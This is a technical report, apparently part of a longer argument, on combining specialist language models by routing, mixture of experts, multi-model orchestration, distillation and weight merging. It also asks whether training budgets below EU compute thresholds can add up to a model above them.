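The simplest router sends each question to one specialist, which answers alone. Running the system then takes little more compute than running that specialist. But the system can't do better on a question than the specialist the router picks, so picking a weaker one lowers the expected score. Suppose a mathematics specialist solves 50% of a set of problems and the other specialists solve 10%. A router that picks the mathematics specialist 80% of the time would score 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42%.

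Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, saw performance drop when they used a general language model to pick the specialist for each question. Their mathematics specialist scored 50.4 on mathematics, while the routed system scored 41.5 with one language model as the router and 21.5 with another.

A mixture of experts routes each token separately, inside the network. Each layer of a modern language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token. A mixture of experts has several feed-forward networks in each layer, called experts. If x is the list of numbers that represents a token at that layer, the layer's output is

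y = Σ g_i(x) FF_i(x),

where FF_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i(x) is its weight. The router gives every expert a score s_i, keeps the k highest and turns them into weights that add up to 1:

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j), summing over the experts it kept.

With scores of 2, 1 and −1 and k = 2, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the last expert doesn't run. The next token or layer may use different experts, so two specialists can contribute to the same sentence, which routing by query does not allow. This could matter for fused problems, in which a single step needs two skills.

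Intact models that share no layers can also write an answer together by averaging their probabilities for each next token. Running n models this way normally takes n times as much computation as running one. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) proves that the text has the same distribution if the system instead picks one model at random for each token, with probability equal to that model's weight in the average, and samples from it alone. Generation is then nearly as fast as with a single model, although every model must still be available.

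### Branch-Train-MiX

Much of the later work builds on a method from Meta called *Branch-Train-MiX*. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia, using 42 to 210 billion tokens per copy. In every layer, they then kept the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original model as four separate experts, and averaged all the other weights, including attention. Finally, they trained the combined model, including the router, on all the data for another 80 billion tokens.

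The table gives average scores on two tests per domain. The last two columns show models trained on the same data without separate specialists.

| Domain | Llama 2 | Domain's specialist | Branch-Train-MiX | Ordinary model, joint training | Mixture of experts, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.6 | 29.2 | 27.4 | 18.3 | 28.1 |
| Code | 16.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 25.8 | 34.7 |
| Knowledge | 37.4 | 39.5 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 34.0 |

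The combined model scored about 94% as high as the specialists in mathematics and code, and it beat the knowledge specialist. It also avoided the specialists' side effects, such as the drop in Llama 2's score on a general-knowledge quiz from 58.5 to 29.9 after training on code. Across five groups of tests, Branch-Train-MiX averaged 47.9, compared with 46.3 for the jointly trained mixture of experts and 44.5 for the ordinary model.

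Combining the specialists this way took much more compute than averaging their weights. The final joint stage took 23% of all the compute used after Llama 2, and it needed every specialist's training data. Most of that stage seems to have gone into making the parts work together, because freezing the experts during a shorter version barely changed the scores. The finished model has 19.7 billion parameters and uses 11.1 billion of them for each token, while a single specialist has 6.7 billion.

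This method preserves only the specialists' feed-forward networks, not the whole models. The experts' labels also only loosely describe what they do once combined. For example, tokens from school mathematics problems went mostly to the code expert and the original model. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) describes an alternative called Branch-Train-Stitch, which leaves every specialist intact and trains small connecting layers between them, but all the full models have to fit in memory.

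### FlexOlmo: experts trained apart

Branch-Train-MiX requires someone to gather all the data in one place at the end. Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo for organisations that can't share their data, such as hospitals and banks, so it needs no joint training.

Every participant starts from the same 7-billion-parameter public model. Each adds one new expert next to the model's feed-forward networks and trains it on private data, keeping those networks and the attention layers frozen. Participants can do this at different times without contacting one another. The experts are compatible later because each learns to work alongside the same frozen model.

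The router comes in pieces too. The score of expert i for a token is

s_i = r_i · x + b_i,

where r_i is a list of numbers belonging to that expert. Its owner sets r_i at first to an average summary of the private documents, then adjusts it while training the expert. Combining the experts simply stacks these lists. The negative constant b_i makes up for the fact that each expert competed only with the public one during training and now has to compete with all the others. Owners can also tune the finished router on public documents that resemble their private ones.

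Shi and colleagues combined the public model with seven experts, each trained on 50 billion tokens from one field. The combined model, FlexOlmo, averaged 52.4 across eleven groups of tests, while the best single model, the public one, averaged 42.4. More unusually, in eight of the eleven groups FlexOlmo beat whichever of the eight single models scored highest in that group. It scored 30.9 against 27.0 on MMLU-Pro, and 54.3 against 52.0 on scientific literature.

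That is better evidence of depth than most weight merges provide, but the gains were small and mainly on broad tests. FlexOlmo scored below the best specialist in mathematics (48.5 against 53.1), poetry (62.2 against 67.5) and code (17.2 against 21.0), three fields where one specialist was clearly strongest. Some of FlexOlmo's advantage may also come from using more computation per token, since it runs four experts at a time, or 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for a single model.

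A smaller version with four experts allows a comparison with joint training.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 42.5 | 50.4 | 22.4 |
| Plain average of the weights | 39.6 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the compute, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

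Averaging kept about a third of the mathematics specialist's score, and FlexOlmo kept all of it. But FlexOlmo's result depended on every contributor following the same training recipe. A version whose experts trained without the frozen public model beside them scored 19.3 in mathematics, while the versions with it scored between 44.9 and 51.5. Someone who downloads unrelated specialists and adds a router would probably get a score closer to 19.3.

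Memory limits how far the design can grow, because each expert is about as large as a full model. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes a Danish variant, FlexMoRE, that replaces most experts with much smaller approximations. Its best version had less than a third of the parameters of the version with full-size experts and outperformed it. Reasoning needed larger approximations than factual knowledge did.

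### BAR: experts with their own post-training

FlexOlmo's experts learned from raw text, as base models do. Developers usually also post-train a useful specialist, first on example answers and then often with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. In April 2026, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues extended FlexOlmo's approach to post-training in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They call their method BAR, for Branch-Adapt-Route. Most of the team works at Ai2, the American research institute behind FlexOlmo.

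The starting point was a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had already been through post-training. As in FlexOlmo, each new expert trained next to a frozen copy of the original feed-forward networks. The mathematics and code experts went through mid-training on more raw text from their field, then training on example answers, then reinforcement learning. The tool-use and safety experts needed only the training on example answers.

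Freezing all the shared layers no longer worked. Reinforcement learning didn't improve mathematics performance, and the tool-use expert scored 20.3 instead of 46.4 because it couldn't learn the special tokens used to call tools. Morrison and colleagues therefore unfroze the shared layers in stages. They kept them all frozen during mid-training, unfroze the input and output layers for training on example answers, and unfroze all of them for reinforcement learning. Afterwards they averaged the shared layers across the experts, froze everything except the router, and trained it on 5% of the example answers.

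| Domain | Initial model | Domain's expert | BAR | Joint retraining, no mid-training | Joint retraining, with mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 48.7 | 55.9 |
| Code | 11.8 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 43.6 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 90.4 |

Retention was at least 0.98 in all four domains. Averaging the weights of ordinary specialists that had gone through the same stages produced a model that barely worked, scoring 6.5 overall against BAR's 49.1. This strongly supports premise 3, because routing preserved skills that averaging destroyed.

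BAR's gain is almost entirely in breadth. The best single expert scored 39.3 overall, nearly ten points below BAR, but mathematics was the only category in which BAR beat the best expert, and the margin was 0.4 points. In chat, BAR scored 38.7, down from the initial model's 48.9. Full joint retraining did slightly better overall, at 50.5, mostly because of code. Branch-Train-MiX, which Morrison and colleagues also tried with the same data, reached 62.1 in mathematics but only 32.1 in code, so fully independent specialists can be stronger individually and still combine unevenly.

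These scores come from running all five of BAR's experts on every token, rather than having the router pick one. With four active, the overall score was 48.2. With two, the mathematics score fell to 23.4, about where the initial model had started, and with one it fell to 12.2. BAR's router mixes experts well but is poor at choosing among them, so preserving the skills takes extra running time as well as memory.

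Experts are also easy to replace. When the researchers swapped in a better code expert and retrained the router, the combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Its scores for mathematics, tool use and safety each changed by less than half a point.

### Separate models that exchange text

Models from competing companies can't share layers, because their designs differ and their weights are often private, but they can still use each other's answers as input. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) popularized this approach. Several models answer a question, another round of models uses all the answers to write improved ones, and a last model produces the final text. With six open models and three rounds, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In that benchmark, a judge model picks the answers it rates higher, so the score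 is weak evidence about performance on hard problems.

Newer systems train a coordinator. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to direct seven others, including GPT-5. For each problem, the Conductor writes a short plan that assigns each subtask to a model and specifies which earlier results that model may see. It learned this by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the final answer was right. Its developer, Sakana AI, later turned the idea into a product called Fugu.

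OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, has a simpler system called Fusion. A panel of models researches a question in parallel, a judge compares their reports, and one model writes the answer. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas tested it in mid-2026 on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks.

The table compares each system with its best member. The April 2026 Fugu figures come from Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, and the June figures come from The Decoder.

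| System | Test | Best member | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor | GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.8 | 87.5 |
| Conductor | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| Fugu Ultra, April | GPQA-Diamond | 94.4 | 95.1 |
| Fugu Ultra, April | SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| Fugu Ultra, June | SWE-Bench Pro | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| Fugu Ultra, June | LiveCodeBench | 88.5 | 93.2 |
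| Fusion: Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | DRACO | 65.3 | 69.0 |

Combinations can beat their strongest member on hard tests, usually by one to five points. Some of these margins are uncertain. The single-model scores in the June table came from the models' own developers, so the runs did not share the same conditions. Fable 5's content filters blocked seven of the DRACO tasks, and Thomas left those tasks out of Fable 5's scores. Combinations can also do worse than their strongest member. The smaller version of Fugu scored 59.0 on SWE-Bench Pro in June, ten points below its best member.

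The Conductor's lead over its best member model also depends on how much output the models are allowed. On GPQA-Diamond, Nielsen and colleagues found a lead of about six points when they restricted every model's output, but under three points when all the models had their maximum budgets.

### Different models or more calls?

In June 2026 the researcher Andrew Trask argued in *Today's Frontier AI companies will never exceed the AI capability frontier again* that the most capable AI system will from now on always be a combination of models. Trask gives two main reasons. Different models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when someone combines their answers. A combination also pools the data and computing power behind all its members, and if a company releases a stronger model, the combination can add it.

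A majority vote can correct individual models' mistakes, but whether it beats the best model depends on how accurate each model is and how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right 78.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote stays at 70%. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, again with independent mistakes, the majority is right only 79.2% of the time, which is worse than using the best model alone.

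In practice, a combination of models can do worse than the best single model. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a vote among twelve models got 88.0% of medical questions right, while the best single model got 88.3% at about a tenth of the cost. Even the best possible committee, chosen with hindsight, reached only 89.4%. Trask could reply that a good combination weights its members and can give the best one all the weight. That would support the claim that a combination need never do worse than its best member, but it wouldn't show how much better a combination can do.

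The potential gain from routing is sometimes large. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) estimates that always choosing the best model for each question would add between 3.5 and 27.8 points. This is an upper limit, because a real router has to predict which model will be right.

A more serious objection is that these systems call models many times but are compared with a single model called once. Thomas's own results support this objection. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.8 alone, 65.5 when Fusion combined two of its reports, and 67.6 when a GPT-5.5 report replaced one of the two. Of the 8.8 points gained, 6.7 came without a second model. Similarly, *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several answers from one strong model often beats mixing models of uneven quality.

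*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared methods at equal running compute, using copies of one 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. A single attempt scored 64.3%. With up to 20 times the compute, a vote among repeated attempts reached 68.7%, and a mixture of agents, in which the copies read one another's answers, reached 71.4%. On questions the model had rarely solved, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 17.4% on average across the methods. Extra compute can therefore improve a model's accuracy on hard questions somewhat without a second specialist.

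Tran and Kiela (2026) found less favourable results for teams in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave one model and several kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require linking several facts. Except at the smallest budget, the single model generally matched or beat the teams. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for the best kind of team.

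Their explanation uses information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single model can see, and M the messages that team members pass on. If the team produces M from C alone, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising the material for a colleague can lose information about the answer but cannot create any. Teams may still win when the material is so long or noisy that a single model uses it badly.

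This argument doesn't carry over to real specialists, because Tran and Kiela built each team from copies of one model, which all had the same knowledge. A specialist with different training can send facts that the other model never learned and that aren't in C, in which case the inequality no longer applies. BAR's mathematics expert scored 22.1 on code, while its code expert scored 50.4. Extra attempts by the mathematics expert might close some of that gap, but adding the code expert closes it directly.

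Two tests compared teams of different models with single models that were given more computation. Nielsen and colleagues let each member model revise its answer up to five times, and the Conductor still scored higher with an average of three steps. This is a weak comparison, though, because Wunderlich and colleagues found that revision lowered accuracy below that of a single attempt. *TRINITY* (2025), which describes another trained coordinator, includes a better comparison in which the single models also got five times as many tokens. The coordinator still scored higher on four benchmarks.

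Combining different models therefore seems to provide a gain that extra computation does not. On three of those benchmarks, TRINITY's score came close to the share of questions that at least one member could answer alone. A router that always picked the right member for each question would score exactly that share, so most of the gain could have come from routing, without solving any question that every member failed.

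## What does it add to train one model on the specialists' outputs?

Routing preserves specialists' skills well, but the system has to store every specialist and often run several at once. Distillation is meant to put the same skills into one model of ordinary size, the student, by training it on the specialists' outputs. Because the student keeps training, it can find weight changes that serve all the skills together, which merging can only estimate.

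### How the student learns

A common form in 2026 is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD. "On-policy" means that the student learns from answers it wrote itself. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the method as the Chinese company Xiaomi uses it. The developer fine-tunes a base model on a broad mix of example answers, then makes several copies. Some copies go through reinforcement learning, each in one domain, and become the specialists. Another copy becomes the student. From then on the specialists' weights stay fixed, and each training step has four parts:

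1. The student writes an answer to a prompt, such as a mathematics problem.
2. The prompt's domain label selects the matching specialist.
3. The specialist processes the student's answer and gives, at every position, its own probabilities for the next token.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

Write p(v) for the student's probability of token v at some position, and q(v) for the specialist's. The loss at that position is

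L = Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v)), summing over all tokens v.

This quantity is called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and large when the student gives a high probability to tokens that have a low probability under the specialist. Training minimises its average over the positions in the student's answers.

A cheaper version uses only the token y that the student actually wrote, and gives it the score

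A = log q(y) − log p(y).

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist would give it 0.1. The score is about −1.6, so the update makes that token less likely. If the student gives 0.4 and the specialist would give 0.8, the score is about +0.7 and the token becomes more likely. Scoring each token gives far more detailed feedback than ordinary reinforcement learning, which usually gives one reward for a whole answer.

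The older way to distil is to fine-tune the student to copy answers the specialists wrote. The student then trains only on the specialists' text, but in use it has to continue its own, and an early mistake can lead to a situation that no example covered. With MOPD, the student makes its own mistakes during training and learns from the specialist's probabilities how to continue from there. *Open-MOPD* (2026) identifies this as the key difference between the two approaches.

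### Results in large models

Ma and colleagues tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The table shows what share of the specialists' gain over the starting model each method kept, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Share of gain kept (%) |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 93.7 |
| Joint reinforcement learning on all domains | 88.2 |
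| Task arithmetic | 85.7 |
| Copying the specialists' answers | 82.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 77.5 |
| Plain average of the weights | 32.8 |

MOPD was also the most even method across domains, keeping between 91% and 95% in each. A second round used new mathematics and instruction-following specialists made from the student, and raised the average to 98.6%.

Xiaomi used the same process for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, and Ma and colleagues report its scores next to those of its teachers.

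| Test | Before distillation | Specialist | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| τ²-Bench, telecoms | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |

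The student scored higher than the specialist on five of the seven tests, but four of those margins are under one point, so it is fairer to say that the student matched the specialists. This supports premise 3, that combining specialists preserves their skills, about as strongly as the evidence from Command A does, and the tests here are harder.

*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models from other developers that use the method. Two Korean developers have used it to combine seven or more specialists. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model with twelve teachers, which cover reasoning (mathematics, science and code), tool use (such as search and office tasks) and behaviour (such as safety and declining to answer when unsure). Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter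 model with seven teachers, six trained by reinforcement learning and one, for software engineering, by fine-tuning on examples.

Upstage adds no reward for correct answers during distillation. This saves computation, because the student writes only one answer per prompt instead of several to compare. Upstage acknowledges that a reward might have let the student surpass its teachers, and says it "deliberately traded away" that chance because it aimed to match twelve strong specialists.

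### When copying or merging would do as well

Ma and colleagues' comparison may make MOPD look better than it is. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tuned each method separately on four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For copying, they used only the specialists' correct answers. With the 8-billion-parameter model, copying kept 98.2% of the specialists' gains on a mix of mathematics, instruction following and database tasks, and MOPD kept 97.9%. Copying took 26 GPU-hours of training and MOPD took 383, or roughly three hours against two days on eight chips. These figures exclude the time spent generating the specialists' answers, which only has to be done once.

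They also reran four published comparisons of on-policy distillation with copying, and the on-policy advantage shrank in all four. Three used a single, larger teacher. The fourth, *Open-MOPD*, used several specialists and had reported 31.2 for its method and 25.7 for copying. In the rerun, its method scored 32.6 and copying scored 32.1, with most of copying's improvement coming from the removal of wrong answers. Weight merging kept 99.0% of the gains at 8 billion parameters and 87.3% at 1.7 billion.

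*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. Its six specialists came from a 35-billion-parameter model and went through large-scale fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so they had moved much further from their starting point.

| Method | Average score | Share of gain kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0 |
| Copying correct answers | 70.48 | 10.7 |
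| Plain MOPD | 71.17 | 30.0 |
| TIES merge | 71.61 | 42.3 |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 73.57 | 97.0 |
| Specialists | 73.67 | 100 |

The percentages look more dramatic than the scores because the specialists had gained only 3.6 points on average, and many of the tests are internal to the company. Still, the two studies most likely differ because of how far their specialists had moved from the starting model. Reinforcement learning alone tends to leave specialists close to that model, where nearly any method of combining them works. Specialists trained separately for longer are harder to combine, whether by distillation or by merging.

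Liang and colleagues first merge the starting model with all six specialists by averaging them. They use the result as the student, which brings its likely next tokens closer to those of its teachers, the specialists. In training, they favour prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the starting model does not, give every specialist equal weight, and keep a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher to protect existing skills. They finish with a short round of training on the skills that still lag.

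In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much merging and distillation each contribute. They took a 30-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, and combined five specialists made from it in fields such as scientific reasoning and reading documents. The base model averaged 58.1, a simple merge of the specialists 67.6, and the best specialist in each field 70.9. Fifty updates of MOPD raised the merged model to 69.8, but the unmerged base model only to 66.5. Merging therefore supplied most of the gain, and distillation recovered about two thirds of what merging had lost relative to the best specialists. Command A also improved with a little training after its merge.

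A shared origin matters here as it does for averaging weights. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model that did not share the student's origin, the student scored 51.6 on AIME 2026, compared with 65.3 under the original specialist and 54.5 before any distillation. With a second version of the loss, training broke down and the score fell below 1. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposed remedy that transfers only the change in each teacher's preferences since its own starting point.

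### Do students exceed their teachers?

Li, Jiang and colleagues found in *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (September 2026) that standard MOPD could fail even to add breadth. They trained specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following from Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. The table gives averages over six tests.

| Model | 9 billion | 4 billion | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.1 | 47.7 | 24.0 |
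| Best single specialist | 58.9 | 50.8 | 28.9 |
| Student of one specialist (best) | 58.5 | 50.9 | 28.8 |
| Student of all three, standard MOPD | 58.4 | 50.3 | 26.6 |
| Student of all three, rebalanced MOPD | 59.6 | 52.5 | 29.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.5 | 53.2 | 32.7 |
| Copying the specialists' answers | 62.6 | 55.9 | 32.9 |

At every size, the student of three specialists scored slightly below the best student of a single specialist and learned little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Li and colleagues traced this to the strength of the feedback. The feedback scores A from the instruction-following specialist varied far more than those from the mathematics specialist. Instruction-following answers made up about 1% of the training text but supplied 94% of the initial push on the 4-billion-parameter student's weights.

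The remedy multiplies the scores in each domain d by

w_d = σ_all / σ_d,

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the scores in that domain and σ_all is the standard deviation over all domains together. The multiplier must stay between 0.25 and 4. If the scores in one domain vary three times as much as the overall set, for example, their weight falls to a third. Rebalancing raised the average by 1.2 to 2.4 points, mostly through better mathematics.

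This is a weakness of the standard method, though training length explains part of it. After twice as many updates, the 4-billion-parameter student of three specialists overtook the student of the code specialist, 51.6 to 51.2, but the 2-billion-parameter one was still behind. Copying and task arithmetic also did better throughout, so the specialists had skills that one model could hold. But the copying runs used different amounts of text and computation, so they don't show which method is better.

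Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, trained a student model that beat the matching specialist on all four kinds of puzzle they tried.

| Model | Knights & Knaves | Quantum Lock | String Manipulation | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching specialist | 57.5 | 46.6 | 32.0 | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| Standard MOPD | 57.1 | 37.7 | 35.5 | 42.1 | 43.1 |
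| Reinforcement learning, no teachers | 64.9 | 43.9 | 35.9 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| Reverse distillation | 80.7 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 55.0 | 58.8 |

Their method, on-policy reverse distillation, is closer to reinforcement learning with hints. A program checks the student's answers and rewards the correct ones. This gives a direction g in which to change the student's token scores. The method also computes d, the direction in which the specialist's own reinforcement learning had changed its preferences, scaled to length 1. It then updates the student along

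g + λ (d · g) d,

with λ normally 0.5. If g is (2, 1) and d is (1, 0), the update becomes (3, 1). The part that lies along the specialist's direction grows by half, and the rest stays the same. If the student's answers earn identical rewards, g is zero and the specialist contributes nothing.

Comparing the rows suggests that the gain comes from combining the student's own reinforcement learning with the specialists' guidance. Imitating the specialists left the student slightly below their average, while reinforcement learning without them took it above them on three of the four puzzles. Adding their guidance made reinforcement learning much more effective. The student also had twice as many parameters as the specialists, 8 billion against 4 billion, which gave it more room to improve.

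The 11-point lead over unaided reinforcement learning partly reflects faster learning. Each trained model's score is an average over five points during training, so a model that learns faster scores higher even if it ends up no better. Park and colleagues found that their student needed 55% fewer updates than unaided reinforcement learning to reach the specialists' level.

This makes the result weaker support for premise 4, that the joined skills permit a harm no parent could support. The extra depth came largely from new training on tasks with checkable answers, which a developer could also give to a single model. Pure imitation lacks this source of improvement, since its loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. Students still make small gains. Liang and colleagues' student beat its perception specialist by 1.3 points, and Chang and colleagues' student beat the specialist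 in physical-world tasks by 1.1. Copying produced a larger gain for Li and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter student, which scored 52.3 on code against the code specialist's 47.4. Practice in several domains may help a student in each of them, but nobody has isolated the cause.

### A version without training

In October 2026, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation*, showed that specialists' answers can guide a merge directly. A model's layers consist largely of tables of weights, W, that turn a list of input numbers x into outputs Wx. For each table, the method looks for merged weights that reproduce every specialist's output on the inputs that specialist normally receives:

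minimise over W: Σ_d E‖Wx − W_d x‖²,

where W_d belongs to specialist d and E is the average over that specialist's inputs. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so no training steps are necessary. The formula comes from an earlier merging method, RegMean. The new part is to take the inputs from the specialists' own long answers.

For a table with a single weight, the solution is an average of the specialists' changes, weighted by their average squared inputs. Suppose specialist A raised the weight by 0.50 and specialist B lowered it by 0.40. If the average squared input is nine times as large in A as in B, the merged change is 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.40 = +0.41, whereas a plain average gives +0.05. With many weights, two specialists whose inputs never overlap can both keep their full changes. If their inputs look the same, the method gives the plain average.

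Yang and colleagues merged a mathematics specialist and a code specialist, both made from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Each specialist answered 256 problems, and the researchers kept only complete, correct answers. The merged model averaged 61.1 on seven tests, against 59.8 for the mathematics specialist and 53.6 for the code specialist. The gain is again in breadth, as the merged model scored below the matching specialist on five tests, tied on one and beat it on one by 0.7 points. On AIME 2025, it scored 38.3 against the mathematics specialist's 43.3.

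Filtering the answers was essential. Some of the mathematics specialist's attempts repeated the same text until they reached the length limit. There were few of these, but they were so long that they dominated the calculation, and the method did no better than task arithmetic on AIME 2025 when they were included.

### What distillation needs that merging does not

A merge takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but MOPD needs a full training run with all the specialists available. In Xie and colleagues' runs, generating the student's answers took 86% to 96% of the time in each step. How to count this extra computing under a threshold is a separate question from how much skill the training preserves.

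The developer also needs prompts from every domain, usually labeled with the specialist the student should learn from. Choosing prompts well takes some knowledge of each field, or at least a way to grade answers, since the best results came from filtering for correct answers or selecting prompts that the student still fails. Grading is easy in mathematics and code but much harder where checking an answer requires an experiment.

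Finally, MOPD needs each specialist's token probabilities on text the student wrote. Anyone with a specialist's weights can compute them, but a company that sells access to a model may return only its text. Copying needs only text, so it is the easier method when the specialists have stayed close to their common origin.

The standard method still sends each prompt to a single specialist. The student learns mathematics from one teacher and code from another, and the tests above score those skills separately. Training it for work that needs two specialists' skills in the same step would require prompts that combine those skills and a teacher able to judge the student's answers.

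## Can training budgets below a compute threshold add up to a capability above it?

Compute thresholds are set in arithmetic operations, while the worry about merging is about capability. The operations used to train several specialists can be added together, though it is easy to do this incorrectly. The evidence suggests that capability doesn't keep pace with this total and grows more slowly with each specialist added.

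### Counting the operations

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, roughly enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 19 trillion tokens of text. Four teams each use another 1 × 10^24 FLOP to make a specialist from it. Someone then merges the four specialists, which takes almost no compute.

| What goes into the sum | Calculation (in units of 10^24) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
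| The base model and one specialist | 8 + 1 | 9 × 10^24 |
| The base model once and all four specialists | 8 + 4 × 1 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| The four specialists' totals | 4 × (8 + 1) | 3.6 × 10^25 |

Every specialist is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The distinct compute behind the merged model, meaning the operations that somebody actually performed to produce its weights, is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The figure of 3.6 × 10^25 is too high because it counts the base model's training four times. In general, the distinct compute behind a merge of n specialists is

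C = C_base + C_1 + … + C_n,

where C_i is only what specialist i added. Summing the specialists' totals overstates this by (n − 1) × C_base.

The highest figure would be correct for four parents that shared no training. But averaging the weights of such models rarely works, so a developer would have to route between them or distil them. Weight merging works best when the parents share most of their training compute, in which case the total rises slowly as parents are added.

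The specialists in the example also use an unusually large amount of compute. For a 70-billion-parameter model, 1 × 10^24 FLOP is enough for about 2.4 trillion tokens of further training. The most heavily trained specialist in Branch-Train-MiX, a 7-billion-parameter model, used 210 billion tokens, or about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. If each specialist used that much compute, the base model in the example would need more than 200 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP. Merging ordinary specialists therefore leaves the total close to that of their base model. None of the three sums comes near the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

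### How the EU rules count a combined model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a developer merges or averages existing weights, or starts training from them, the compute that produced those weights counts towards the new model's total. The provider of the merged model in the example therefore could not report only the compute used for the merge.

The guidelines' annex on compute has no specific instruction for a base model that several parents share. Its general rule is to count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The natural reading is to count the base model's training once, because it happened once. That gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for the Commission to presume systemic risk. So premise 1, that each specialist falls below the threshold, can be true while the merged model is above it. Applying the rule still depends on someone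 adding up the compute.

That may be difficult in practice. Someone who merges public specialists can read the number of parameters from the files but must rely on the original developers for the number of training tokens. The Commission accepts estimates that providers judge accurate to within 30%. The merged model in the example exceeds the threshold by only 20%, so an estimate within that margin could fall on either side of it.

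Some of the compute used in merging is hard to classify. Providers need not count compute spent on evaluations toward the threshold, or on experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them. Cohere spent far more compute evaluating candidate merges than making them. Those evaluations determined the final mixing weights, so they arguably contributed to the model's capabilities.

Distillation follows a different rule. Providers need not count the compute used to train the teacher models, but if the student learns from unpublished text that a model generated, they must count the compute spent generating it, including answers they later discarded. Two models with similar skills could therefore have different official totals, depending on whether the developer merged the specialists or trained a student on them. This is hard to defend as a measure of capability, since distilled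 students retain their teachers' skills about as well as the best merges do. The Commission notes that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, and it can also designate a capable student model that falls below the threshold.

The same rule applies to a mixture of experts made from existing specialists as to other reused weights. Separate models that only exchange text share no weights, and the annex contains no method for adding up their compute.

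The EU has started to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers must document the assumptions behind their compute estimates, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

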